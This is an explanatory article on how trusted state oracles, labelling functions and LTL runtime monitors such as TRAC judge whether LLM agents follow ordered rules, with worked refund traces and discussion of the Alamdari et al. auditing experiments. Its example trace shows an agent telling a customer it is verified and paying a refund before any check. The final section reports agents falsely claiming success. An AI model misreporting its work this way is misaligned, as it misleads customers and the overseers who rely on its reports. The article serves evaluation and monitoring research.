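# Trusted state oracles and labelling functions in judging the behaviour of AI agents

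## What is a trusted state oracle?

A trusted state oracle is a mechanism, separate from an AI agent, that reports which facts were true at each step of the agent's work, and whose reports an evaluator accepts as correct. The agent is usually a language model with access to software tools. It receives a message or a tool's output, takes an action such as looking up an order or paying out money, and repeats this until the task ends. To judge whether the agent broke a rule, the evaluator takes the facts at each step from the oracle and then works out whether that sequence of facts breaks the rule.

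The facts need to come step by step because many rules concern order. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) gives the example of a refund policy that requires approval before a refund and limits the amount. The refund call alone isn't enough to judge compliance, which also depends on what the agent did earlier.

In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) gave language models the logs of other agents' actions and asked them to list the rule violations. In one version of the experiment, they added statements about the true state of the world beside each action and explained them in the prompt under the heading "STATE ORACLE (TRUSTED)". They instructed the model to treat the statements as ground truth and not to infer or override them, even if they contradicted what it would have concluded by itself.

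### A refund, step by step

Suppose a customer-service agent must follow the rule "no refund before the identity is verified". Real agent tests contain similar rules. *τ-bench* (2024) is a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline. Its retail policy, as quoted in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), requires the agent to confirm the user's ID, by email or by name and zip code, before it proceeds with any task.

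| Step | What reaches the agent | What the agent does | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer asks for a refund | Asks for the order number and an email address | { } |
| 2 | Order number | Looks up the order: delivered, 60 dollars | { } |
| 3 | Email address | Replies "Thank you, you are verified" without running the identity check | { } |
| 4 | Customer says to go ahead | Pays out 60 dollars | {*refund*} |
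| 5 | Payment confirmation | Runs the identity check; the address matches the account | {*verified*} |
| 6 | Customer asks when the money will arrive | Gives a date and closes the case | {*verified*} |

The table is a trace, which is the recorded sequence of the agent's steps, each with its input, action and resulting state. Some authors, including Bollig (2026) in *Runtime Verification*, use "trace" for the sequence of labels alone. A proposition is a yes-or-no statement about one step, and there are two here. *Verified* means "the customer's identity is verified", and once true it stays true. *Refund* means "this step pays out a refund", so it is true only at step 4.

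The label of a step is the set of propositions reported true after the action at that step. Any proposition not in the label counts as false. The empty label at step 3 is therefore a report that the customer's identity is not yet verified, regardless of what the agent has just told the customer.

A labelling function is any mechanism that produces such labels. Alamdari and colleagues write it as

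L : (I × O)⁺ → 2^P

where I is the set of possible inputs to the agent, O the set of its possible outputs (its actions), and P the set of propositions. The superscript plus means "a non-empty sequence of", and 2^P is the set of all subsets of P, which for two propositions has four members. So L takes the whole history of inputs and outputs up to a step and returns the set of propositions that hold there. Sometimes the latest pair is enough: the payment at step 4 is visible in the action itself. At step 6 it isn't. The agent only gives a date, and *verified* belongs in the label because of what happened one step before.

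Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for writing rules about order. It builds them from propositions and operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". "Always" means that a condition holds at every step. "Eventually" means that it holds now or at some later step. Alamdari and colleagues use the example of a valid invoice that must eventually be paid, where paying months later complies with the rule as fully as paying at once. "Until" means that one condition keeps holding up to the step at which another becomes true.

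With "always", the refund rule requires that at every step, if the label contains *refund*, it also contains *verified*. Step 4 breaks this rule. "No refund until the identity is verified" is slightly different, because "until" in standard LTL also requires that the identity is eventually verified. A customer who never proves their identity and never gets any money would leave that rule unfulfilled. The "always" version allows this case and is probably what the shop meant, but it depends on *verified* staying true once the check has succeeded. It also can't distinguish the order of events within a step, so an action that paid and verified together would receive both propositions and pass.

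### Monitor, judge and checker

Labels are only raw material, and evaluators have different ways of getting from a trace to a verdict.

A monitor is a program that reads the labels in order and reports after each one whether the rule is violated, satisfied or still open. On the refund trace, the rule is open after steps 1 to 3 and violated at step 4, and the identity check at step 5 comes too late to undo the violation. The "still open" verdict is necessary because the monitor has read only the beginning of a run that may continue for a long time. Bollig describes this as a limit of watching a system while it runs.

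A judge is a language model that an evaluator asks to read a trace and name the rules the agent broke. If the judge receives only the trace, it must establish the facts as well as apply the rules. It can also receive labels with the trace, as in the prompt above.

A checker is a program that inspects the environment, usually once at the end of a task, and reports success or failure. Each task in τ-bench is annotated with the changes that a correct agent would make to the shop's or airline's database. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) says the agent succeeds if the final database is identical to the one correct outcome and its replies contain the required information, which a program tests by searching the replies for fixed strings. This works well for checking whether the customer got what they were owed, but it can fail completely for checking whether the agent acted in the right order. If the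 annotated outcome were a refund of 60 dollars, an agent that verified before paying would leave the same final database as the agent in the table, and the checker would pass both.

A state oracle is a labelling function outside the agent whose labels the evaluator takes as ground truth, the answer against which other answers are scored. It can feed a monitor or a judge. It may use the same technology as any other labelling function, but the evaluator has decided to stop questioning whether its labels are right.

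### What can do the labelling

Alamdari and colleagues count many familiar tools as labelling functions, including classifiers, unit tests and human feedback. For an evaluator, the important difference between them is the information each kind uses.

- A simulator's own state is the most direct source. When the agent acts in a simulated world, the program that runs the world already holds every fact as a variable, and a few lines of code can turn the variables into propositions. Alamdari and colleagues obtained their trusted labels this way, in a truck-delivery puzzle, a text-based cooking game and a text-based science laboratory.
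- A database comparison reads the stored records and compares them with the records that ought to be there. Benchmarks mostly do this once, at the end, which yields one label for the whole run. To get a label for every step, someone would have to write down the right contents for every step.
- A unit test is a short program that asserts one condition about the state, for instance that exactly one refund exists for this order. AppWorld, a benchmark of 750 tasks across nine simulated apps, uses such tests for task completion and also for unintended changes, according to the comparison of benchmarks in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026).
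- A test on the tool calls reads the traffic between the agent and its tools and leaves the state behind it alone. Xiao and colleagues build their propositions like this: whether the agent called a certain tool, whether an argument or a result matches a pattern, whether the caller holds a permission, how many calls there have been. The same call and session record always give the same answer. A test on a result has to wait until the tool has returned one.
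- A trained classifier reads text or sensor data and assigns a label that it has learned from examples.
- A language model reads a description of the step together with a proposition and answers whether the proposition holds. Alamdari and colleagues also ran their monitor on labels made this way, some of which were wrong.
- A human can read any of the above. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey of how testers decide whether a program behaved correctly, call the human the final source when no automatic method is adequate, because people know the informal expectations and norms that nobody wrote down. The price is time and money.

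These sources can give different labels for the same step. At step 3, a simulator variable or a test on the tool calls would give the empty label, since no identity check has run. A language model given only the conversation might well output *verified*, because the agent has just written that the identity is verified.

Bollig's notes model such limits by letting each observer see only some of the propositions. For each step, the observer sees the true label with the other propositions deleted. If an error is among the deleted propositions, a step with the error and a step without it can look identical, and even a careful reader can't distinguish them unless the error leaves a visible mark elsewhere in the trace. A labeller that sees only the chat has this problem when a separate system checks identity silently.

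### Where the idea comes from

The mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, which has four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each move. A *labelled* Markov decision process adds a set of propositions and a labelling function. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) cites 2014 work by Fu and Topcu for this model. In its simplest form, used in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (2024), the labelling function L : S → 2^P maps each state to the set of propositions true in it.

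*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) makes the label depend on the state before an action, the action itself, and the state after it, L : S × A × S → 2^P. The labels are used in tasks where the reward depends on the past. In the running example, an agent on an office floor plan must fetch coffee and bring it to an office without stepping on the decorations. The agent's position on the grid does not show whether it has been to the coffee machine, so position alone cannot determine the reward. The labelling function outputs events such as "coffee" and "office", and a small finite-state machine, the reward machine, tracks progress through the task. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the office if it got the coffee first and broke no decorations on the way. The refund rule has the same structure, with verification in place of coffee.

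Klassen and McIlraith co-wrote both this paper and *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, and the later labelling function is recognisably the earlier one with a different input. An outside evaluator of a language model usually cannot see states, only inputs and outputs. A single output may reveal only part of what matters, so L now takes a history.

The word "oracle" has been used in software testing for much longer. Barr and colleagues trace "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by William Howden. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) explains the term using a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. If a tester runs the function on 1900 and gets the answer "no", the oracle is whatever confirms that 1900 was not a leap year. For most real programs, the right answer is not known in advance and takes a lot of effort to work out, which testers call the oracle problem.

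Barr and colleagues define a test oracle as a function that takes a sequence of inputs and observations and returns a verdict of "acceptable" or "not acceptable". The function may return no verdict for some sequences. A state oracle only reports facts and leaves the verdict to the monitor or the judge.

### What "trusted" claims

To call a state oracle trusted is to make three claims about it.

The oracle is outside the agent. The agent must change the world to do its job, but it does not write the oracle's report about the world. The agent's sentence at step 3 is part of the trace and does not count as a label.

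A trusted state oracle's labels are correct, meaning that every proposition in them is true, and complete, meaning that they include every relevant proposition that is true. Alamdari and colleagues define a perfect labelling function by these two properties, and the guarantee they prove for their monitor holds only for such labels. Completeness is easier to overlook. A proposition missing from a label is treated as false, so if a labeller missed the identity check, an honest refund would be judged a violation. Even a perfect labeller can't report a proposition that nobody defined. Without a proposition for "the amount is within the limit", perfect labels over *verified* and *refund* will never reveal an overpayment. Alamdari and colleagues concede that it may be hard to determine all the propositions that need labels.

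These claims are assumptions, and testers have long been wary of them. *The proposal of a novel software testing framework* (2014) quotes a textbook by Binder in which a "perfect oracle" is "completely trusted", accepts every specified input and always produces a correct result. Barr and colleagues reserve "ground truth" for an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, and add that it cannot be known except in the most trivial cases. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats real oracles as heuristics, which are useful but sometimes lead to the wrong decision. Evaluators of AI agents tend to use "ground truth" more loosely, for whichever answer they score the others against, even though that answer can be wrong.

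How reasonable the assumption is depends on where the labels come from. Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what one could point to in defence of a verdict, separately from its measured error rate. They note that "LLM-as-a-judge" names a way of producing a verdict without giving a reason to believe it. In a simulator, one can point to the program that defines the world. If the variable for *verified* is false, the customer is not verified, because the variable is all that being verified means in that world (though the code that turns variables into propositions can still have bugs). So Alamdari and colleagues had good grounds for the word in their prompt. A shop's live database provides weaker grounds. Its identity field records that some check succeeded at some time, and the record can be out of date or belong to somebody else's account.

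## How do labels become a verdict?

Once an evaluator accepts the oracle's labels, deciding whether the labelled behaviour breaks a rule is a calculation. For rules in linear temporal logic, a program of about twenty lines can do it. Alamdari and colleagues call their version TRAC, short for Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance, and prove that its verdicts are correct whenever the labels are correct. Defining what a rule means on a trace that hasn't ended yet is harder.

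### What a formula means

LTL formulas consist of propositions, the constants True and False, the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and ∨ (or), and two temporal operators, "next" and "until". Each has a meaning at step i of an infinite sequence of labels. The Greek letters stand for formulas of any length.

- A proposition holds at step i if the label of step i contains it.
- ¬φ holds if φ does not, φ ∧ ψ holds if both parts do, and φ ∨ ψ holds if at least one does.
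- "next φ" holds at step i if φ holds at step i + 1.
- "φ until ψ" holds at step i if ψ holds at some step j, which is i or later, and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including j.

A sequence satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the sequence's first step. The other operators are abbreviations. "Eventually φ" means "True until φ", and "always φ" means "¬ eventually ¬φ".

For the refund rule, plain "until" is too strict, since some customers never prove their identity. Weak until allows for them:

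φ weak-until ψ = (φ until ψ) ∨ always φ

The refund rule, R for short, is then

R = ¬*refund* weak-until *verified*

If *verified* never becomes false after becoming true, the same traces break R and the earlier rule "always, if *refund* then *verified*". The two rules would differ if verification could expire, for example if the session timed out and *verified* became false again. A refund after that would break the "always" rule but not R, which requires nothing more once *verified* has been true.

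### Three verdicts for an unfinished trace

The definition above requires an infinite sequence, which a monitor never has. Alamdari and colleagues therefore use LTL₃, a three-valued reading of LTL that Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart introduced in 2006. The verdict on the labels so far is "violated" if every infinite continuation violates the formula, "satisfied" if every infinite continuation satisfies it, and "not violated or satisfied yet" (called "open" here) otherwise.

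Under this definition, no finite log can settle some sensible rules, such as the requirement that every valid invoice must eventually be paid. Whatever has happened so far, the agent could still pay every invoice and receive no more, or receive a new one and never pay it. A log that ends with an unpaid invoice therefore gets the same verdict as a log in which the agent paid them all.

This is correct for a system that is still running, but it's probably not what the evaluator wants for a closed case. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2024) distinguishes partial traces, which are the beginnings of longer ones, from completed traces, which have no continuation. The oldest finite-trace versions of LTL are for completed traces, and under these an invoice still unpaid at the end is a violation. The alternative is to give the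 rule a deadline. Alamdari and colleagues do this in their cooking game, where the agent may take the knife only if it will chop, slice or dice something within the next four steps. If it hasn't done so by the fourth step, it violates the rule at that step.

### Progression

A monitor that applied the definition directly would have to consider infinitely many continuations after every step. Progression avoids this by rewriting the formula after each label into one that the rest of the trace must satisfy. The technique is also used in automated planning for goals that concern a whole sequence of actions.

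Write prg(φ, σ) for what remains of φ after the label σ. The rules are:

| Formula | What remains after the label σ |
|---|---|
| a proposition p | True if p is in σ, otherwise False |
| True or False | the same constant |
| ¬φ | ¬prg(φ, σ) |
| φ ∧ ψ | prg(φ, σ) ∧ prg(ψ, σ) |
| φ ∨ ψ | prg(φ, σ) ∨ prg(ψ, σ) |
| next φ | φ |
| φ until ψ | prg(ψ, σ) ∨ (prg(φ, σ) ∧ (φ until ψ)) |
| eventually φ | prg(φ, σ) ∨ eventually φ |
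| always φ | prg(φ, σ) ∧ always φ |

The line for "until" covers two cases. Either ψ holds now and the obligation is over, or φ holds now and the whole obligation carries over to the next step. Weak until isn't in the list, but its rule follows from its definition and has the same form, with "weak-until" in place of "until". For the refund rule this gives

prg(R, σ) = prg(*verified*, σ) ∨ (¬prg(*refund*, σ) ∧ R)

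Two propositions allow only four labels. The empty label gives False ∨ (¬False ∧ R), which simplifies to R, so the formula is unchanged. The label {*refund*} gives False ∨ (¬True ∧ R), which is False. Any label that contains *verified* gives True, whether or not it contains *refund*.

The table below applies this to the trace from the previous section and to a compliant run. In the earlier trace, the agent paid at step 4 and ran the identity check at step 5. In the compliant run, it ran the check at step 3, as soon as it had the email address, and paid at step 4.

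| Step | Violating run: label | Remaining formula | Verdict | Compliant run: label | Remaining formula | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | { } | R | open | { } | R | open |
| 2 | { } | R | open | { } | R | open |
| 3 | { } | R | open | {*verified*} | True | satisfied |
| 4 | {*refund*} | False | violated | {*refund*, *verified*} | True | satisfied |
| 5 | {*verified*} | False | violated | {*verified*} | True | satisfied |
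| 6 | {*verified*} | False | violated | {*verified*} | True | satisfied |

The late check at step 5 has no effect on the violating run, because False always progresses to False. In the compliant run, the verdict is "satisfied" one step before any money moves, because nothing the agent does after verification can break R. The "always" version of the rule would stay open to the end of the same run, because the formula doesn't rule out a later violation. An "open" verdict at the end of a log therefore means that the agent has complied so far for an "always" rule like this one, but that it hasn't yet done what the rule requires for an "eventually" rule.

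### The TRAC algorithm

TRAC begins with the rule as its current formula and an empty witness, which is the evidence it will report with its verdict. At each step it does the following:

1. It passes the next input to the agent and receives the agent's action. When auditing a log, it reads both from the log.
2. It sets the verdict to "open".
3. It calls the labelling function on the whole history, including the new action, and gets a label.
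4. It progresses the current formula with that label.
5. It compares the result with the formula from the step before. If they differ, it adds a record to the witness, with the step number, the input, the action, the label and the new formula.
6. If the new formula is False, it changes the verdict to "violated". If it is True, it changes the verdict to "satisfied".
7. It reports the verdict and the witness.

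Because of the comparison in item 5, the witness leaves out every step that made no difference to the rule. For the violating run, it has a single record, which is enough to check the verdict by hand. The record contains the step number (4), the customer's request to go ahead, the payment of 60 dollars, the label {*refund*} and the formula False. The witness leaves out step 3, where the agent told the customer they were verified without having checked, although anyone asking why the agent paid would want to see that step.

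The comparisons only work if the formulas are simplified first. Taken literally, the progression rules turn R into "False ∨ (¬False ∧ R)" after an empty label, which is a different string from R, so the witness would record every step. Removing the constants is easy but isn't always enough. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of a rule that something must eventually be picked up and, at some later step, put down. After a pickup, progression yields "eventually *putdown*, or else the original rule". Fulfilling the original rule also requires putting something down, so this is equivalent to "eventually *putdown*". A program that only removes constants won't make this simplification, and each further pickup will add another copy of "eventually *putdown*" to the formula. Bauer and Falcone (2016), in *Decentralised LTL Monitoring*, acknowledge that progressed formulas can grow with the number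 of events, and report that some simplification rules normally prevent it.

With several rules, the evaluator can progress each formula separately or join them with ∧ into one. The truck-delivery audit by Alamdari and colleagues has 27 rules, many of them much like the refund rule, such as "package 2 should be delivered before package 1". If the joined formula became False, the evaluator would still have to find out which of the 27 rules the agent had broken, whereas progressing the formulas separately shows this immediately.

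### Starting again after a verdict

In basic TRAC, the first "violated" or "satisfied" is final. One wrong label early in a long trace could therefore fix the verdict for the rest of it, and an agent that broke a rule once would get the same verdict as one that broke it fifty times. Alamdari and colleagues wanted to check for "reasonable compliance" and measure how often an agent breaks a rule. Their variant, TRAC with Reset, reports each verdict, then restores the original formula and empties the witness. It is one of several recovery strategies that Maggi and others described in 2011 for monitoring business processes.

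On the violating run, TRAC with Reset reports a violation at step 4, returns to R, and reports "satisfied" at steps 5 and 6. The number of times a rule counts as broken therefore depends partly on the recovery strategy.

A reset also discards whatever the formula had recorded about the past, so anything the rule still needs afterwards has to be in the labels. The reset does no harm in the refund example, because *verified* stays in the label after the check. If the proposition instead meant "an identity check succeeds at this step", it would be true only at step 3 of the compliant run. The monitor would report "satisfied" there and reset to R. At step 4, the label would contain a refund but no check, so the monitor would report a violation even though the agent had done everything properly.

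### Progression or an automaton

Most runtime monitors use an automaton instead. Bollig describes them as Moore machines, which have a finite set of states, a starting state, a table that gives the next state for each state and label, and an output for each state. The refund rule needs only three states. The machine starts in "open" and stays there on an empty label. It moves to "violated" on {*refund*} and to "satisfied" on any label that contains *verified*, and it never leaves either state. The three states correspond to the formulas R, False and True that progression produced. An automaton builder computes all the states beforehand, whereas progression computes each one when the trace reaches it.

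Once the automaton exists, each step takes one table lookup, but the table can be enormous. *On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (2018), which handles rules with time limits, uses an automaton whose size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The paper also describes a known, less demanding method for safety rules, which are rules whose violations can always be detected after finitely many steps. Any safety rule that LTL can express has an equivalent of the form "always ψ", where ψ refers only to the present and the past. For example, the refund rule becomes "always, if *refund* then *verified* now or earlier". Monitoring a rule in this form takes time and memory proportional to its length at each step.

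Alamdari and colleagues give three reasons for preferring progression. It keeps the rules separate, so the monitor can identify which one the agent broke. An evaluator can add or remove a rule without rebuilding anything. And the remaining formula is readable, so it can also be added to the agent's prompt when a violation seems likely. An evaluator could get much the same benefits as the first two by running a small automaton for each rule, which weakens those reasons. The third is harder to match, because an automaton's state is usually just a number.

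Neither method can refer to individual customers or orders, because propositions have no internal structure. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* instead translates rules into first-order logic, which can refer to individual things, and checks each proposed tool call with an automatic solver. Its authentication rule requires that the user ID found by an earlier lookup belong to the order's owner. With LTL, the labelling function has to do this matching. *Verified* must mean that the owner of this particular order is verified. If it only means that somebody is verified, the monitor will apply the wrong rule, even though it is working correctly.

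### The soundness theorem

Theorem 4.1 of Alamdari and colleagues is the guarantee that depends on perfect labels. Given a labelling function that never assigns an incorrect proposition and assigns all the relevant ones, any LTL formula ψ and any finite history of inputs and outputs, the theorem states that TRAC is sound:

- if TRAC returns "violated", no extension of the history can satisfy ψ;
- if TRAC returns "satisfied", no extension of the history can violate ψ.

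The published proof sketch consists of a reference to a theorem by Bauer and Falcone. Written out, the argument has three steps.

For any label σ and infinite sequence w, σ followed by w satisfies φ exactly when w satisfies prg(φ, σ). Bauer and Falcone prove this by induction on the structure of φ. Applying this result once per step shows that the labels so far, followed by w, satisfy ψ exactly when w satisfies the remaining formula.

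If the remaining formula is False, no continuation of the labels satisfies ψ, because no sequence satisfies False. If it is True, every continuation satisfies ψ.

The argument so far is pure logic and holds for any sequence of labels, including a wrong one. The theorem needs its condition only to draw conclusions about what the agent actually did, because those require each label to contain exactly the relevant propositions that were true at that step.

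In the first row of the progression table, progression replaces a proposition with True if it is in the label and with False if it is missing. The two halves of the condition justify these replacements: True is justified if the labelling function never assigns an incorrect proposition, and False if it assigns every relevant one.

The violation verdict at step 4 depends on the label being right about both what it includes and what it leaves out. *Refund* is in the label, so the evaluator assumes that the payment really happened. *Verified* is not, so the evaluator also assumes that the oracle did not miss a successful check. The "satisfied" verdict at step 3 of the compliant run depends only on what the label includes, because *verified* is in the label and that alone makes the formula True. An error in a label can therefore undermine one verdict without affecting another.

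The theorem is about basic TRAC. After a reset, a verdict covers only the trace since the reset. The verdict "satisfied" at step 5 of the violating run is correct for the trace from step 5 onwards but incorrect for the whole trace.

### Why some verdicts come late or never

The theorem does not cover "open" verdicts, and TRAC sometimes returns "open" when the labels have already settled the verdict, because progression is sound but incomplete. Bauer and Falcone's *Decentralised LTL Monitoring* (2011), which contains the first version of the result behind the theorem, claimed that the LTL₃ verdict is open whenever progression leaves something other than True or False. The 2016 version drops this claim and gives counterexamples.

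Progression handles a formula part by part, but the LTL₃ verdict on a formula can't always be worked out from the verdicts on its parts. Amjad and colleagues illustrate this with "eventually a, or eventually not a". Before the first step, both halves are open, yet the whole is certain to be true. In "eventually b, or eventually not c", both halves are also open, and so is the whole. No rule for combining two open verdicts could therefore get both formulas right.

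One of Bauer and Falcone's counterexamples is "next next True". Every trace satisfies it, but progression needs two steps to reduce it to True. Another contains the formula "either b happens eventually, or b never happens", which is also true of every trace. Until b happens, progression turns this formula back into itself and the verdict stays open. *Adventures in Monitorability* (2019) points out that a delay doesn't matter on an infinite trace, since the verdict still arrives. But an agent's log ends, and if the verdict is due one step after the last entry, the evaluator never gets it.

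A stronger simplifier would solve the problem. Amjad and colleagues give a machine-checked proof that progression is complete if the simplifier is powerful enough. But such a simplifier would have to recognise every formula that is always true, which is a PSPACE-complete problem, and all known methods for such problems can take exponential time in the worst case. Bauer and Falcone suggest doing the check once, before monitoring starts. They also doubt that it is often necessary, because the formulas that cause trouble contain redundancy that people seldom write into real specifications. They generated thousands of formulas for their experiments and never ran into the problem. The refund rule doesn't have it either, since its formula becomes False at the step where the violation becomes certain.

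This reassurance applies to single formulas, but a company's policy usually contains many. Suppose one rule says that an approved refund must eventually be paid, and another forbids refunds once an account is frozen. If the shop approves a refund and then freezes the account before paying, the agent can no longer comply with both rules. Yet each rule is still open on its own, so a monitor that progresses them separately will report no problem. To detect the conflict, the evaluator would have to join the rules into one formula and test after each step whether any continuation could still satisfy it, which brings back the computationally demanding check.

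## What do trusted labels buy an evaluator?

An evaluator can already catch a good deal by reading a log, and trusted labels should improve on that. They make verdicts repeatable, because the same labels and formula always give the same answer, whereas a language model asked twice about one log may give two different answers. Each verdict comes with a witness that a person can check. The evaluator also stops depending on the agent's own account, which included a false claim at step 3 of the refund trace. Finally, labels separate recognising what was true at each step from working out whether the order of those facts breaks a rule, two skills that a judge must otherwise exercise at once.

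Repeatability and witnesses follow from how a monitor works, so nobody needs an experiment to establish them. They are most useful for comparing versions of an agent. Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, argues that if the scorer is deterministic, any change in the score after a new prompt or model must come from the agent. That change may still be chance, since an agent can behave differently from run to run. How much the other two properties help an evaluator must be measured, and the evidence is more mixed.

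### The auditing experiment

Alamdari and colleagues had several language models act as agents in three text environments, told them the rules, and kept the logs. In the trucks puzzle, one truck with four loading areas had to deliver 20 packages under 27 rules. The cooking game had four rules, such as examining any item in the step after taking it. In the science laboratory, the agent had to use a thermometer and follow five rules, such as measuring a substance's temperature before putting it in a box.

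They then compared four ways of auditing the logs:

- A zero-shot judge received the log and the rules in English, and had to mark each action as compliant or as a violation of particular rules.
- A few-shot judge also received one to three examples of compliance or violation for each rule.
- A few-shot judge with labels also received the propositions that were true at each step, taken from the simulator.
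- TRAC with Reset, the variant that restores the rule after each verdict, ran on labels that a language model had produced.

The ground truth was the output of TRAC with Reset on the simulator's labels. The design is easier to see as a grid:

| | A language model finds the facts | The simulator supplies the facts |
|---|---|---|
| A language model applies the rules | Zero-shot and few-shot judges | Few-shot judge with labels |
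| TRAC with Reset applies the rules | TRAC with a language model as labeller | The ground truth |

The score was F1, which combines precision, the share of reported verdicts that are correct, and recall, the share of correct verdicts that the auditor reported. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum. If a log contains five violations and an auditor reports six, four of them correctly, its precision is 4/6, its recall is 4/5 and its F1 is about 0.73. Alamdari and colleagues counted correctly reported satisfactions as well as violations, and averaged over 40 runs.

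The F1 scores appear only in a chart with 95% confidence intervals, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the differences. TRAC with a language model as labeller scored highest throughout. Even small labelling models, combined with TRAC, beat the largest models working as judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an expensive model, did worse as a judge than a small model did as a labeller. If this holds up, an auditor could do without a frontier model.

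The models listed in the paper are old by now. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B date from 2024, and GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from the first half of 2025. We don't know how later models would do as judges in these environments.

### Why didn't perfect labels help the judges?

More surprisingly, the top row of the grid shows that giving a judge the simulator's labels did not reliably raise its F1 score, even though the "STATE ORACLE (TRUSTED)" prompt included the instruction "If the oracle contradicts what you would have inferred, the oracle is correct." The judge did not need to recompute the state, and could use only the current action, past actions and the oracle's statements for the current step. A rule counted as violated if the oracle's statements and the action "jointly contradict the rule". Even if the oracle already showed an illegal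 state, the final instruction was that "the violation must be attributed to the action that caused it".

Alamdari and colleagues conclude that the judges have difficulty reasoning about patterns that extend over time, not just recognising facts. This is plausible, but the labels may have added little for other reasons.

The log already showed many of the facts. An entry such as "LOAD package1 into area a1" includes the action, the package and the place, and most of the rules in the cooking game and the laboratory concern actions logged this way. A label that repeats the action gives the judge almost no new information. The exceptions are rules about hidden state. For example, checking that a loading area is free requires keeping track of what is in the truck. In the refund case, a separate system may check identity without leaving a log entry, so the label could be the only evidence of the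 check. The experiment therefore doesn't show that labels are useless when the log leaves out something important.

The prompt may also have limited the judge's use of the labels. Read literally, it forbids the judge to consult the labels of earlier steps. TRAC also receives one label at a time, but its remaining formula carries forward the information it needs from earlier steps. The judge had to reconstruct that information from the actions, which the labels should have made unnecessary.

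### Was TRAC marked against its own answers?

In the grid, the ground truth is in the same row as TRAC with a language model's labels. The same program applies the same formulas in both cells, and only the labels differ. TRAC therefore gets a perfect score whenever the language model labels every step correctly, even if a sensible person would disagree with the verdicts.

Judges don't have this protection. Suppose the agent in the refund example had paid 60 dollars at step 4 and another 20 at step 5, still without an identity check. TRAC with Reset would report a second violation at step 5. A judge might treat both payments as one continuing violation and report only the first. The shop's policy doesn't specify how to count them, yet the second would count as a missed violation in the judge's F1 score. The credit for satisfactions raises a similar problem, because the judge can answer only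 "compliant" or "violation" and so can't report that a rule has been permanently fulfilled.

Mistakes in the formulas would also go unnoticed. Alamdari and colleagues wrote the rules for the cooking game and the laboratory in English, which the judges read, and translated them into LTL by hand. If a formula misstated a rule, the ground truth would be wrong too, and a judge that had understood the English correctly would lose points. This is less of a worry for the trucks puzzle, whose rules came from an international planning competition and already had a formal version that could be compiled into LTL.

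They did take some care to state their conventions. For example, the English version of the knife rule specifies the step at which the judge must report a violation. But an independent ground truth would have been better, such as labels from people who marked violations in a sample of the logs without seeing TRAC's output. Without one, it's hard to tell how much of TRAC's lead comes from better reasoning and how much comes from being scored against labels that follow its own counting conventions.

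### The synthetic traces

The best reply to the circularity objection is a further set of tests in the same paper. Alamdari and colleagues asked models only whether a complete trace satisfied a rule, so the results did not depend on how anyone counted repeated violations or which step they blamed.

The traces were random. Each step was a sentence such as "Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer", so recognising the facts was trivial. Nor could a model guess what was coming from knowledge of the world, as it might guess that a payment follows an invoice. Half the traces satisfied the rule, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Each configuration had 40 samples across 10 random seeds. There were two rules:

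- The simple rule required that some event A happens and that some event B happens later.
- The complex rule was a branching tree of such requirements, four levels deep, with 16 permitted paths that all end in the same event.

They did not run TRAC on these traces, because with correct labels it makes no mistakes.

In one test, the distance between A and B grew from 1 step to 1000. On the simple rule, the smaller models began to fail at a distance of about 10 and fell to nearly random performance, while the frontier models of the time stayed accurate. On the complex rule, the frontier models deteriorated too. Two other tests showed the same pattern, with the smaller models deteriorating even on simple rules and the frontier models only on complex ones. One of these tests increased the number of rules the models had to judge at once from 1 to 20, and the other increased the number of objects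 described at each step, most of which were irrelevant.

This partly answers the objection by showing that judges make mistakes about time even when the facts are obvious and TRAC isn't used in the scoring. But the tests could isolate the causes better. The trace got longer as the distance grew, so length alone could explain some of the decline. For complex rules, the average distance between events also changed with the number of rules, from about 23 steps for one rule to 117 for five and down to 40 for twenty. The drop between one rule and five may therefore be due as much to distance as to the number of rules.

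The models were prompted to answer only "VALID" or "INVALID". That suits a model that reasons privately before answering, but it keeps other models from working through the trace first. The models also had no tools. A judge that could write and run a short search program would probably find these tests easy, and Alamdari and colleagues suggest model-written monitors as future work.

They also stated each of seven rules in three ways: in informal English, in precise English, and in precise English with the LTL formula added. No version reliably improved accuracy. One informal rule was that whenever a square appears, a fox should not appear until a circle does. The formula used the strict "until", as in the first version of the refund rule, so a judge that read the sentence in its ordinary sense could be marked wrong if no circle ever appeared. The precise version stated that a circle must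 eventually appear.

So these results give an evaluator with a few simple rules and a 30-step log little reason to distrust a good judge's reasoning. The case for a monitor becomes stronger as logs get longer and rules become more numerous or complex.

### When the agent says it succeeded

Customer-service logs are usually short, but an evaluator still has to decide whose account to believe. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies "false success", where an agent claims to have completed a task but the environment shows that it failed. In one example, an airline agent tells the customer that it has updated the reservation and refunded $686, but the database has no record of this.

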